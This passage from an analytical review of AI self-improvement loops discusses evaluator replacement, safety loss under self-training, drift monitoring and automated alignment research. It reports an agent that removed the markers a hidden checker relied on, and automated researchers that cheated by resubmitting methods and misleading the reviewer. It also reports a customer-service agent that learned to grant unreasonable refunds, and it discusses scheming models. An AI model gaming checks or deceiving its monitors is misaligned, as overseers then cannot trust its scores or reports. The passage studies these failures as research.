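In this model, a loop can reach its plateau without outside information but needs some to get past it. Sun and colleagues tested this by replacing some of the selected answers with answers from DeepSeek-V3, a much larger model. On the harder problems, accuracy ended 1.2 points higher for Phi-4-mini and 3.4 points higher for Llama-3.2-3B than with self-improvement alone. On the easier problems, it ended 0.1 points higher for Phi-4-mini and 0.8 points lower for Llama, which had already come close to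 DeepSeek-V3's accuracy. Whether the outside answers arrived in the first epoch, in the eighth or throughout made little difference, as the theory predicts. All these figures are for the problems used in training.

### Holding the evaluator fixed, then replacing it

Scores from different rounds are not comparable if the scorer changes continuously, but agents may outgrow a scorer that never changes. *The Red Queen Gödel Machine* (Iacob, Jovanović et al., 2026) proposes a compromise that builds on the Huxley-Gödel Machine.

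1. During an epoch, here a stretch of the search, one fixed evaluator scores the agents. The search meanwhile produces modified evaluators as well as modified agents.
2. At the end of the epoch, the system tests the current evaluator and its challengers on an anchor, a fixed set of examples with known verdicts.
3. The evaluator with the highest cautious estimate of accuracy takes over. In a tie, the current one stays.
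4. After a replacement, the system erases all scores that depended on the old evaluator.

The cautious estimate is the fifth percentile of a distribution based on the test results. An evaluator that is right on 45 of 50 examples gets 80%, while one that is right on 9 of 10 gets only 64%. Epochs double in length, so the total amount of re-scoring of old agents stays in proportion to the evaluation budget.

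If every estimate is within $\epsilon$ of the evaluator's true accuracy on the anchor, a replacement can lower that accuracy by at most $2\epsilon$. If the comparisons are exact, every replacement raises it. But small losses could add up over repeated replacements. With estimates off by up to two points, ten replacements could lower accuracy by as much as 40 points.

Iacob and colleagues tested the system on paper writing, mathematical proofs and programming. In one experiment they kept the same paper reviewer throughout, and by the end it accepted all 75 of the writing agent's validation papers, so the score could no longer guide the search. When they replaced the reviewer during the run, reviewer accuracy on the anchor ended above 90%, compared with 78% for the fixed reviewer, though the margins of error were wide.

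In the main experiment, a panel of four AI reviewers accepted 38.8% of papers by a writer that evolved with its reviewer. The panel accepted 21.8% of papers by a writer from a search that cost about the same but kept its reviewer fixed. All four reviewers accepted more of the first writer's papers, and three of them came from outside the search that produced it, so the improvement was not specific to the writer's own reviewer. However, no human experts judged the papers, and AI reviewers may be swayed by the same superficial features.

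The programming results are less conclusive than they look. On DeepSWE, a benchmark of long software tasks, the new system's best coder passed 23 of 28 held-out tasks (82.1%), compared with 21 (75.0%) for the search without a reviewer. The new system also produced this coder after only three replacements, when its reviewers still accepted nearly every patch (a proposed code change), good or bad.

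The next table shows how the DeepSWE reviewers treated patches that passed or failed the benchmark's tests. It leaves out the starting reviewer and another that received only one failing patch.

| Reviewer, in order of use | Anchor score | Passing patches accepted | Failing patches accepted | J | w |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.22 | 95.6% | 100% | −0.04 | 1.05 |
| Second | 0.22 | 94.1% | 92.9% | 0.01 | 0.99 |
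| Third | 0.22 | 91.6% | 83.8% | 0.08 | 0.91 |
| Fourth | 0.22 | 88.9% | 81.8% | 0.07 | 0.92 |
| Fifth | 0.36 | 92.0% | 92.0% | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| Last | 0.48 | 35.0% | 20.8% | 0.14 | 0.59 |

If reviewers alone decided which versions survived and the inflow rate were 1%, the misaligned share in the two-type model without repairs would settle at about 12% under the fourth reviewer and 2.5% under the last. Under the first or fifth, misaligned versions would take over. The real search avoided this because it also scored coders with tests.

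### What ties a new evaluator to the true objective

In Eicher's simulations, the evaluator improved because the program raised the correlation between signal and value. In the Red Queen Gödel Machine, any such improvement has to come from the anchor. In an informal account of the project, Iacob and colleagues compare the anchor to a floor that keeps the evaluation from drifting, but acknowledge that it also limits the evaluation to what the anchor can measure.

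The mathematical guarantee concerns how accurately the reviewer matches the anchor's labels, whether or not those labels are right. For paper reviewing, the anchor is a set of past decisions to accept or reject papers. If those decisions favoured fashionable topics, replacement would make the reviewer better at reproducing that bias. The loop would then settle on the anchor's bias, much as a loop with a fixed verifier settles on the verifier's bias.

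An accurate anchor can still fail to represent what the system now produces. The fifth DeepSWE reviewer scored clearly higher on the anchor than the fourth, but it could not distinguish passing from failing patches in the search. This may be chance, because it saw only 25 failing patches. The last reviewer's advantage did carry over to the search. On 337 patches that earlier reviewers had also judged, it accepted 19% of the failing ones, compared with 85% for the earlier reviewers. But it also accepted only 47% of the passing ones, compared with 89%.

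Iacob and colleagues tried to cover new outputs by adding AI-written papers that the previous reviewer had accepted and rewarding the next reviewer for rejecting them. This corrected a known bias. The reviewer from the search with a fixed evaluator had accepted AI-written papers up to 1.9 times as often as human ones, while the new reviewer accepted about 30% of each. However, the new reviewer's accuracy on human papers was 80%, compared with 88% for the lenient reviewer. The added papers also had no verdicts of their own. The method assumes that a good reviewer would reject them, so it would penalise a reviewer for accepting a good one.

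The anchor supplies outside information that isn't updated as the loop runs. If comparisons are exact, an anchor with 100 equally weighted examples allows the evaluator to be replaced at most 100 times, because each new evaluator must get at least one more example right than the last. After that, the evaluator stops improving, while the agents may continue to change. If its accuracy then declines, as Chojecki assumes, the loop needs new labels, preferably for the kinds of output the agents have only recently begun to produce.

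## Measured misbehaviour over repeated rounds of AI self-modification

Most safety tests examine an AI system at a single moment, so they cannot show whether misbehaviour compounds from round to round, as Anthropic has warned it might. *Your Agent May Misevolve* (Shao, Ren and colleagues, 2025) tested several self-improving systems before and after they changed, and in some cases during the process, and found that most became less safe.

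### Safety before, during and after self-training

In a method called Absolute Zero, a language model writes its own coding problems and learns by solving them. A Python interpreter checks the solutions, and the model also earns rewards for writing problems it can learn from. Shao and colleagues used four safety tests to compare Qwen2.5 models before and after this training. Three of the tests, given to all four models, measure the percentage of safe answers to harmful requests. The fourth, RedCode-Gen, consists of requests for malicious software and counts only clear refusals as safe. It was given only to the two models specialised in code.

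| Model | HarmBench | HEx-PHI | SALAD-Bench | RedCode-Gen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base, 7 billion parameters | 64.0% → 59.5% | 59.0% → 56.3% | 75.4% → 69.2% | – |
| Base, 14 billion | 64.8% → 57.0% | 70.3% → 58.7% | 78.2% → 70.8% | – |
| Coder, 7 billion | 70.5% → 63.5% | 70.0% → 59.3% | 82.1% → 72.7% | 31.3% → 0.6% |
| Coder, 14 billion | 66.5% → 60.8% | 55.3% → 45.0% | 73.4% → 67.7% | 32.5% → 5.0% |

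Results got worse in all 14 comparisons. HarmBench has 400 requests, so each of its percentages has a standard error of about 2.4 points. Chance alone could explain the smallest drop, but it could hardly explain the whole table.

Part of the decline in measured safety may reflect greater competence. On HEx-PHI, for example, an answer counts as safe unless it fulfils the harmful request completely, so a model that complies badly is still scored as safe. Greater competence does not explain the decline on RedCode-Gen, where most of the models' refusals disappeared.

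Shao and colleagues trained the two smaller models for 200 steps and ran HarmBench every ten steps to track the decline. The percentage of safe answers drifted downwards, and they report no level at which it settled. But 200 steps may be too few to see one. In the two-type model with $w = 1$, an inflow rate of 0.1% and a repair rate of 0.3%, 45% of the distance to the steady state would remain after 200 rounds. With measurements this noisy, such a curve would be hard to tell from a decline that never stops.

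Extra safety training afterwards raised the smaller base model from 59.5% to 62.75% on HarmBench, still short of its original 64.0%.

Shao and colleagues also tested a computer-use agent that had trained on tasks that became harder as it improved. The rate at which it completed unsafe actions rose from 39.5% to 55.3%. On phishing websites it rose from 18.2% to 71.4%, but in cases involving CAPTCHAs it fell from 44.4% to 12.5%. The test had only 140 cases across ten categories, so the figures for single categories are rough.

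### Changes to memory and workflow

An agent can also improve while its language model stays the same, by changing its notes or the order of its steps. SE-Agent, a coding agent run here with Qwen3-Coder-480B, spent three rounds on 50 software problems and wrote down what it learned. With these notes in its instructions, it refused 54.4% of the RedCode-Gen requests, down from 99.4%, and the rate of successful attacks rose from 0.6% to 20.6%.

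The notes may not be the only cause of the drop in refusals. Before the three rounds, the agent's instructions were one short sentence. Afterwards they also included long passages about software engineering and a suggestion to use them for the current task. A comparison with unrelated text of the same length would have shown how much the content mattered. When Shao and colleagues told the agent to treat its memories only as references, refusals recovered to 66.9%.

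In another experiment, a simulated customer-service agent with a memory system called AgentNet dealt with customers for 100 rounds. Another AI rated its replies, and the agent stored the ratings. Every ten rounds, the researchers tested it with ten questions. Its behaviour was stable until round 60, when it suddenly became much less safe. The logs showed that it had recently granted an unreasonable refund and received a high rating for it. From then on it associated refunds with high ratings.

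This sudden change is more like what happens in the loop that keeps only one version, where a single accepted mistake changes the whole system, than like the gradual rise in a large population. Shao and colleagues describe only one simulation of this length, so the timing of the change, at round 60, is weak evidence of how long such a change usually takes.

The third system, AFlow, searches for better sequences of steps for coding tasks. After 20 iterations, its best workflow generated three solutions independently and then combined or chose among them. Refusals on RedCode-Gen fell from 36.3% to 5.6%. Shao and colleagues found that the final step could favour a detailed solution over a cautious one, such as code that contacted an attacker's server over code that only printed a message.

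If each attempt has a 36.3% chance of being a refusal and the three attempts are independent, all three will be refusals only 4.8% of the time. A final step that always chose a non-refusal when one was available would therefore produce nearly the measured drop, even if the language model were no more willing to help. But attempts at the same request probably aren't independent, so this may not be the full explanation.

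Shao and colleagues also tested agents that write a tool for one task and reuse it on another. On average, 65.5% of the second tasks involved unsafe behaviour. This rate is high, but there was no earlier measurement to compare it with.

### Whether anything selected for unsafe behaviour

Nothing in Absolute Zero rewarded harmful answers, but safety fell even when the model's self-generated training data contained no explicitly harmful material. The simplest explanation is that the new training disrupted the effects of earlier safety training and the score did not penalise unsafe answers. This corresponds to a relative pass rate of one in the two-type model.

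But coding practice never rewards a refusal, so it may strengthen a general habit of doing whatever the prompt asks. The relative pass rate would then be above one, even though nobody scored safety. Shao and colleagues suggest that safety training is easily eroded and that repeated feedback strengthens a focus on completing goals, but they did not run an experiment to separate these two explanations. Training with random rewards might help separate them, since it would change the weights without consistently rewarding task completion.

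In the customer-service simulation, bad behaviour directly earned higher ratings. The link is less clear in AFlow, where the search selected a workflow that wrote better code and also refused less often.

Gong, Bi and colleagues (2026), in *Evolutionary Safety of Recursive Self-Improving AI*, distinguish between a safety property that wears away, a scorer that selects the wrong updates, and a fault that later versions inherit. They caution that similar failures in several descendants do not prove inheritance, because the failures may have another shared cause. They also note that showing cumulative harm requires evidence from intermediate versions. The comparisons of SE-Agent and AFlow before and after improvement therefore show a loss of safety, but not that the loss grew with each round.

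### Measuring drift from the first answer

Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues (2026), in *SAHOO*, followed Qwen3-8B through up to 20 cycles of revising its own answers. One cycle goes as follows.

1. The model answers a task.
2. The system compares the answer with a reference solution, checks explicit constraints, such as valid code or no fabricated facts, and measures how far the answer has moved from the first one.
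3. It turns the results into a new prompt that asks for a better answer.

The loop revises prompts and answers, with no described step that retrains the model. The reference solution also supplies information about the true objective in every cycle, an advantage that many self-modification loops lack.

The distance from the first answer is called the Goal Drift Index:

$$\text{GDI} = 0.38\,D_{\text{meaning}} + 0.29\,D_{\text{distribution}} + 0.21\,D_{\text{structure}} + 0.12\,D_{\text{words}}.$$

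The first term compares numerical representations of the two answers' meaning. The second compares recent answers as a group with the original ones, the third compares features such as length and number of lines, and the fourth compares vocabulary. Sahoo and colleagues fitted the weights to human judgements of drift in a few trial runs. The loop stops if the index exceeds a threshold of 0.44.

They used 63 tasks of each type.

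| Task type | Quality, first to last | Average drift | Constraint violations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programming | 0.672 → 0.795 | 0.320 | 0 |
| Mathematics | 0.689 → 0.805 | 0.330 | 0 |
| Truthfulness | 0.678 → 0.704 | 0.354 | 170 |

Truthfulness improved least and accounted for all 170 recorded violations, perhaps because its constraints are harder to satisfy than a rule that code must run. Of these violations, 91 were fabrications and 48 were overconfident statements.

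Drift rose and then levelled off after three to five cycles. This looks like a steady state, but the stopping rule could produce part of the effect, because the average stays low if answers that drift too far leave the experiment. Sahoo and colleagues did not run the loop without monitoring, so we cannot tell from the results how much drift their safeguards prevented. They also give conflicting figures for the share of tasks that converged, 27.5% in one place and 91.5% in another.

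According to the paper's formula, drift should approach $Lg/(1-L)$, where $g$ is the rise in quality per cycle and $L$ is the fraction of drift that carries over. The formula does not fit the measurements well. Drift can come within 10% of its final level in five cycles only if $L$ is at most about 0.63. A final drift of 0.35 would then require quality to rise by about 0.2 per cycle, more than ten times the average gain in programming.

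A larger problem is that drift is itself a proxy for misalignment. If the first answer to a mathematics problem is wrong, correcting it counts as drift. Changing one digit in a correct answer can make it wrong while barely changing the index. Sahoo and colleagues acknowledge that if the original model is misaligned, the index measures distance from misaligned behaviour. In that case, a loop that selected for low drift would preserve the original faults.

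### A perfect score from a disabled detector

The agent in SAHOO's loop cannot edit the drift index, but one agent in the Darwin Gödel Machine removed the markers that a hidden checker needed to detect invented tool use. Zhang and colleagues scored each agent in this experiment on only three tasks. On each task, an agent could earn up to one point for avoiding invented tool use, and could earn a second only if the checker found none. The best honest agent they describe scored five out of six, and the cheating agent scored six.

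The change looked like ordinary tidying because it replaced the markers with a more structured record of each tool call, and a comment in the code described it that way. Sakana AI's *The Darwin Gödel Machine*, an account by the company that took part in the project, reports that agents removed the markers in more than one case. The researchers noticed because the archive records every modification, and they would have picked the wrong agent if they had relied on the score alone.

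If the system picked parents strictly in proportion to their scores, the cheating agent would be 1.2 times as likely to become a parent as the best honest one. In the two-type model, cheating agents would take over if an advantage of this size lasted. One agent in one run of 150 iterations cannot show whether the advantage would have lasted, especially because the system also gives less weight to agents that already have many children.

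### AI systems that improve the alignment of other AI systems

A similar loop can make AI safer if its score measures safety. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) gave teams of five Claude Opus 4.8 agents the task of reducing one kind of misbehaviour in a small language model. They studied ten kinds, including deception, reward hacking and sycophancy (agreeing with users at the expense of the truth).

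1. Each agent reads earlier research and the other agents' results, then proposes a training method.
2. Another copy of Opus 4.8 checks the code for forbidden shortcuts, such as training on benchmark data.
3. The agent trains the small model for about 30 minutes.
4. A separate evaluator scores the trained model on three to five safety benchmarks and disqualifies the method if general ability has fallen significantly.
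5. The agent posts the result and starts again, for up to 48 hours.

For each benchmark, the evaluator calculates what fraction of the gap between the untrained model's score and a perfect score the method has closed, then takes the geometric mean of these fractions. A method that closes 60% of the gap on two benchmarks and none on a third scores zero, although the ordinary average would be 40%. This prevents the agents from neglecting any measured benchmark.

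For all ten failures, the highest-scoring method also improved results on a benchmark that the agents had never seen or optimised. The researchers then chose methods for Petri, an auditing tool in which an AI tries to provoke misbehaviour over several turns of conversation. The trained models behaved better in almost every comparison. The methods also worked on models up to 4.7 times as large. However, improvements from optimising a single benchmark did not generalise.

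In a further experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 spent about 60 hours testing more than 50 sets of training data on an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a somewhat more capable model that had already received some alignment training. The best set contained about 2,400 examples and brought the model to an alignment score of 65% in the Petri audit, compared with 72% for the released version. The comparison covers only the ten kinds of misbehaviour in the study.

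The agents build on earlier research findings, but each method in the main experiments starts with the same small model, so these experiments do not follow a chain of AI generations. Chen and colleagues also did not test whether the improvements persist after extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks. This gap is important because harmless coding practice was enough to weaken safety in Shao and colleagues' models.

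After the runs, a monitor searched all 1,601 trajectories (records of the automated researchers' work) for cheating, and Opus 4.8 reviewed the suspicious ones. It confirmed cheating in 39, or 2.4%. In 26 of these, the agent resubmitted an unchanged method, hoping for a lucky score. In ten it imitated a benchmark's format in its training data, and in eight it tried to mislead the reviewer. Some trajectories fell into more than one category. Only one cheating submission, a lucky repeat of a method that already worked, reached the top three on its leaderboard, and none became a reported result.

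The 2.4% rate includes only detected cheating. If the monitor missed half the cases, the true rate would be nearly 5%. The agents, the code checker and the final reviewer all used the same language model, so they might share blind spots. Chen and colleagues note that their agents did not try hard to evade detection, and that an agent more intent on its score might manipulate evaluations or tamper with scoring.

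### How correct-looking research could mislead

Three months before that study, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at the British government's AI Security Institute argued in *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (2026) that automated alignment research could produce convincing but badly wrong safety assessments. They consider a plan in which each generation of AI helps to show that the next is safe, and argue that such errors could occur even if no AI deliberately sabotages the work.

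The plan depends on judgements that people cannot reliably check, such as how much an honesty test reveals about a more capable model's real-world behaviour. Training on human approval removes the errors that reviewers notice and leaves those they miss. AI systems may also make unfamiliar kinds of mistakes, and they can produce research faster than people can carefully review it. If people notice the mistake only after they have deployed a misaligned system, it may be too late to correct.

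Even sound studies can mislead when they share an assumption. Suppose there is a 20% chance that a new model is scheming, meaning that it secretly pursues a goal of its own. Researchers run ten studies to look for signs of scheming, each with a 30% chance of missing them and no chance of a false alarm. If the studies are independent and all find nothing, the chance that the model is scheming falls to about one in 680,000. But if there is a 5% chance that all ten rely on a wrong assumption that would make them miss any scheming model, it falls only to about one in 80.

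Bowkis and colleagues point out that AI researchers that share weights and training data are especially likely to make correlated errors. More studies of the same kind would hardly help in this example, because the shared assumption accounts for almost all of the remaining risk.

Chen and colleagues answer part of this argument by choosing problems whose benchmarks people had selected in advance. Their held-out tests and audits show that the agents did more than learn the quirks of the scores they optimised. This is direct evidence about an error that worries Bowkis and colleagues, and it supports using AI for this kind of work.

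Bowkis and colleagues place such work at an early stage of automation, where people still choose the targets and decide what the results mean. Success on ten known problems does not show that a model has no unknown ones. Chen and colleagues accept this limit and note that agents cannot optimise against a failure that no benchmark measures. Anthropic found in October 2026 that training data can pass safety screening and still make a model misaligned.

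Bowkis and colleagues do not measure how often automated research contains errors that nobody catches. They cite current models that cheat on impossible coding tasks or lie about having finished their work, but people caught those errors. They propose an experiment in which one team has an AI hide mistakes in a collection of papers and another team tries to find them. This would estimate the false positive rate of research review, at least for deliberately hidden mistakes.

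### Estimates of inflow, pass rates and change over rounds

The clearest measurements of change over time are Shao and colleagues' tests during self-training and in the customer-service simulation. SAHOO also reports a measurement for each cycle, but it measures distance from the first answer rather than the misaligned share. SE-Agent's observed drop in refusals could come from losing 18% of the remaining refusals in each of the three rounds, or from a sudden loss in the first round.

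None of these experiments isolates the inflow rate. In the 7-billion-parameter Coder model, the share of safe answers on HarmBench fell by 7 percentage points, a net loss of about 10% of the answers that had been safe. This could happen if a tenth of the safe answers became unsafe and no unsafe ones became safe, or if a fifth became unsafe and about a quarter of the unsafe ones became safe. Counting the questions that changed in each direction would distinguish these cases. The measured inflow and repair rates would still include any effect of the rewards, because training changes behaviour and selects it at the same time.

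The relative pass rate is even harder to estimate, because it requires both good and bad versions from the same loop. The automated research study comes closest if we count a place in the top three as a pass. Assuming one leaderboard for each of the ten failures, 1 of 39 cheating methods passed, compared with 29 of 1,562 others. The ratio of these rates is 1.4, but because only one cheating method passed, the true value could plausibly be anywhere from almost zero to about eight. The ratio also measures cheating by the automated researchers, not misalignment in the models they trained.

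AFlow scored workflows on coding over 20 iterations of search, but Shao and colleagues tested only the starting workflow and the best one for safety. Testing every workflow, including the rejected ones, would have given a more useful estimate by showing how often the search produced unsafe workflows and whether the coding score favoured them.
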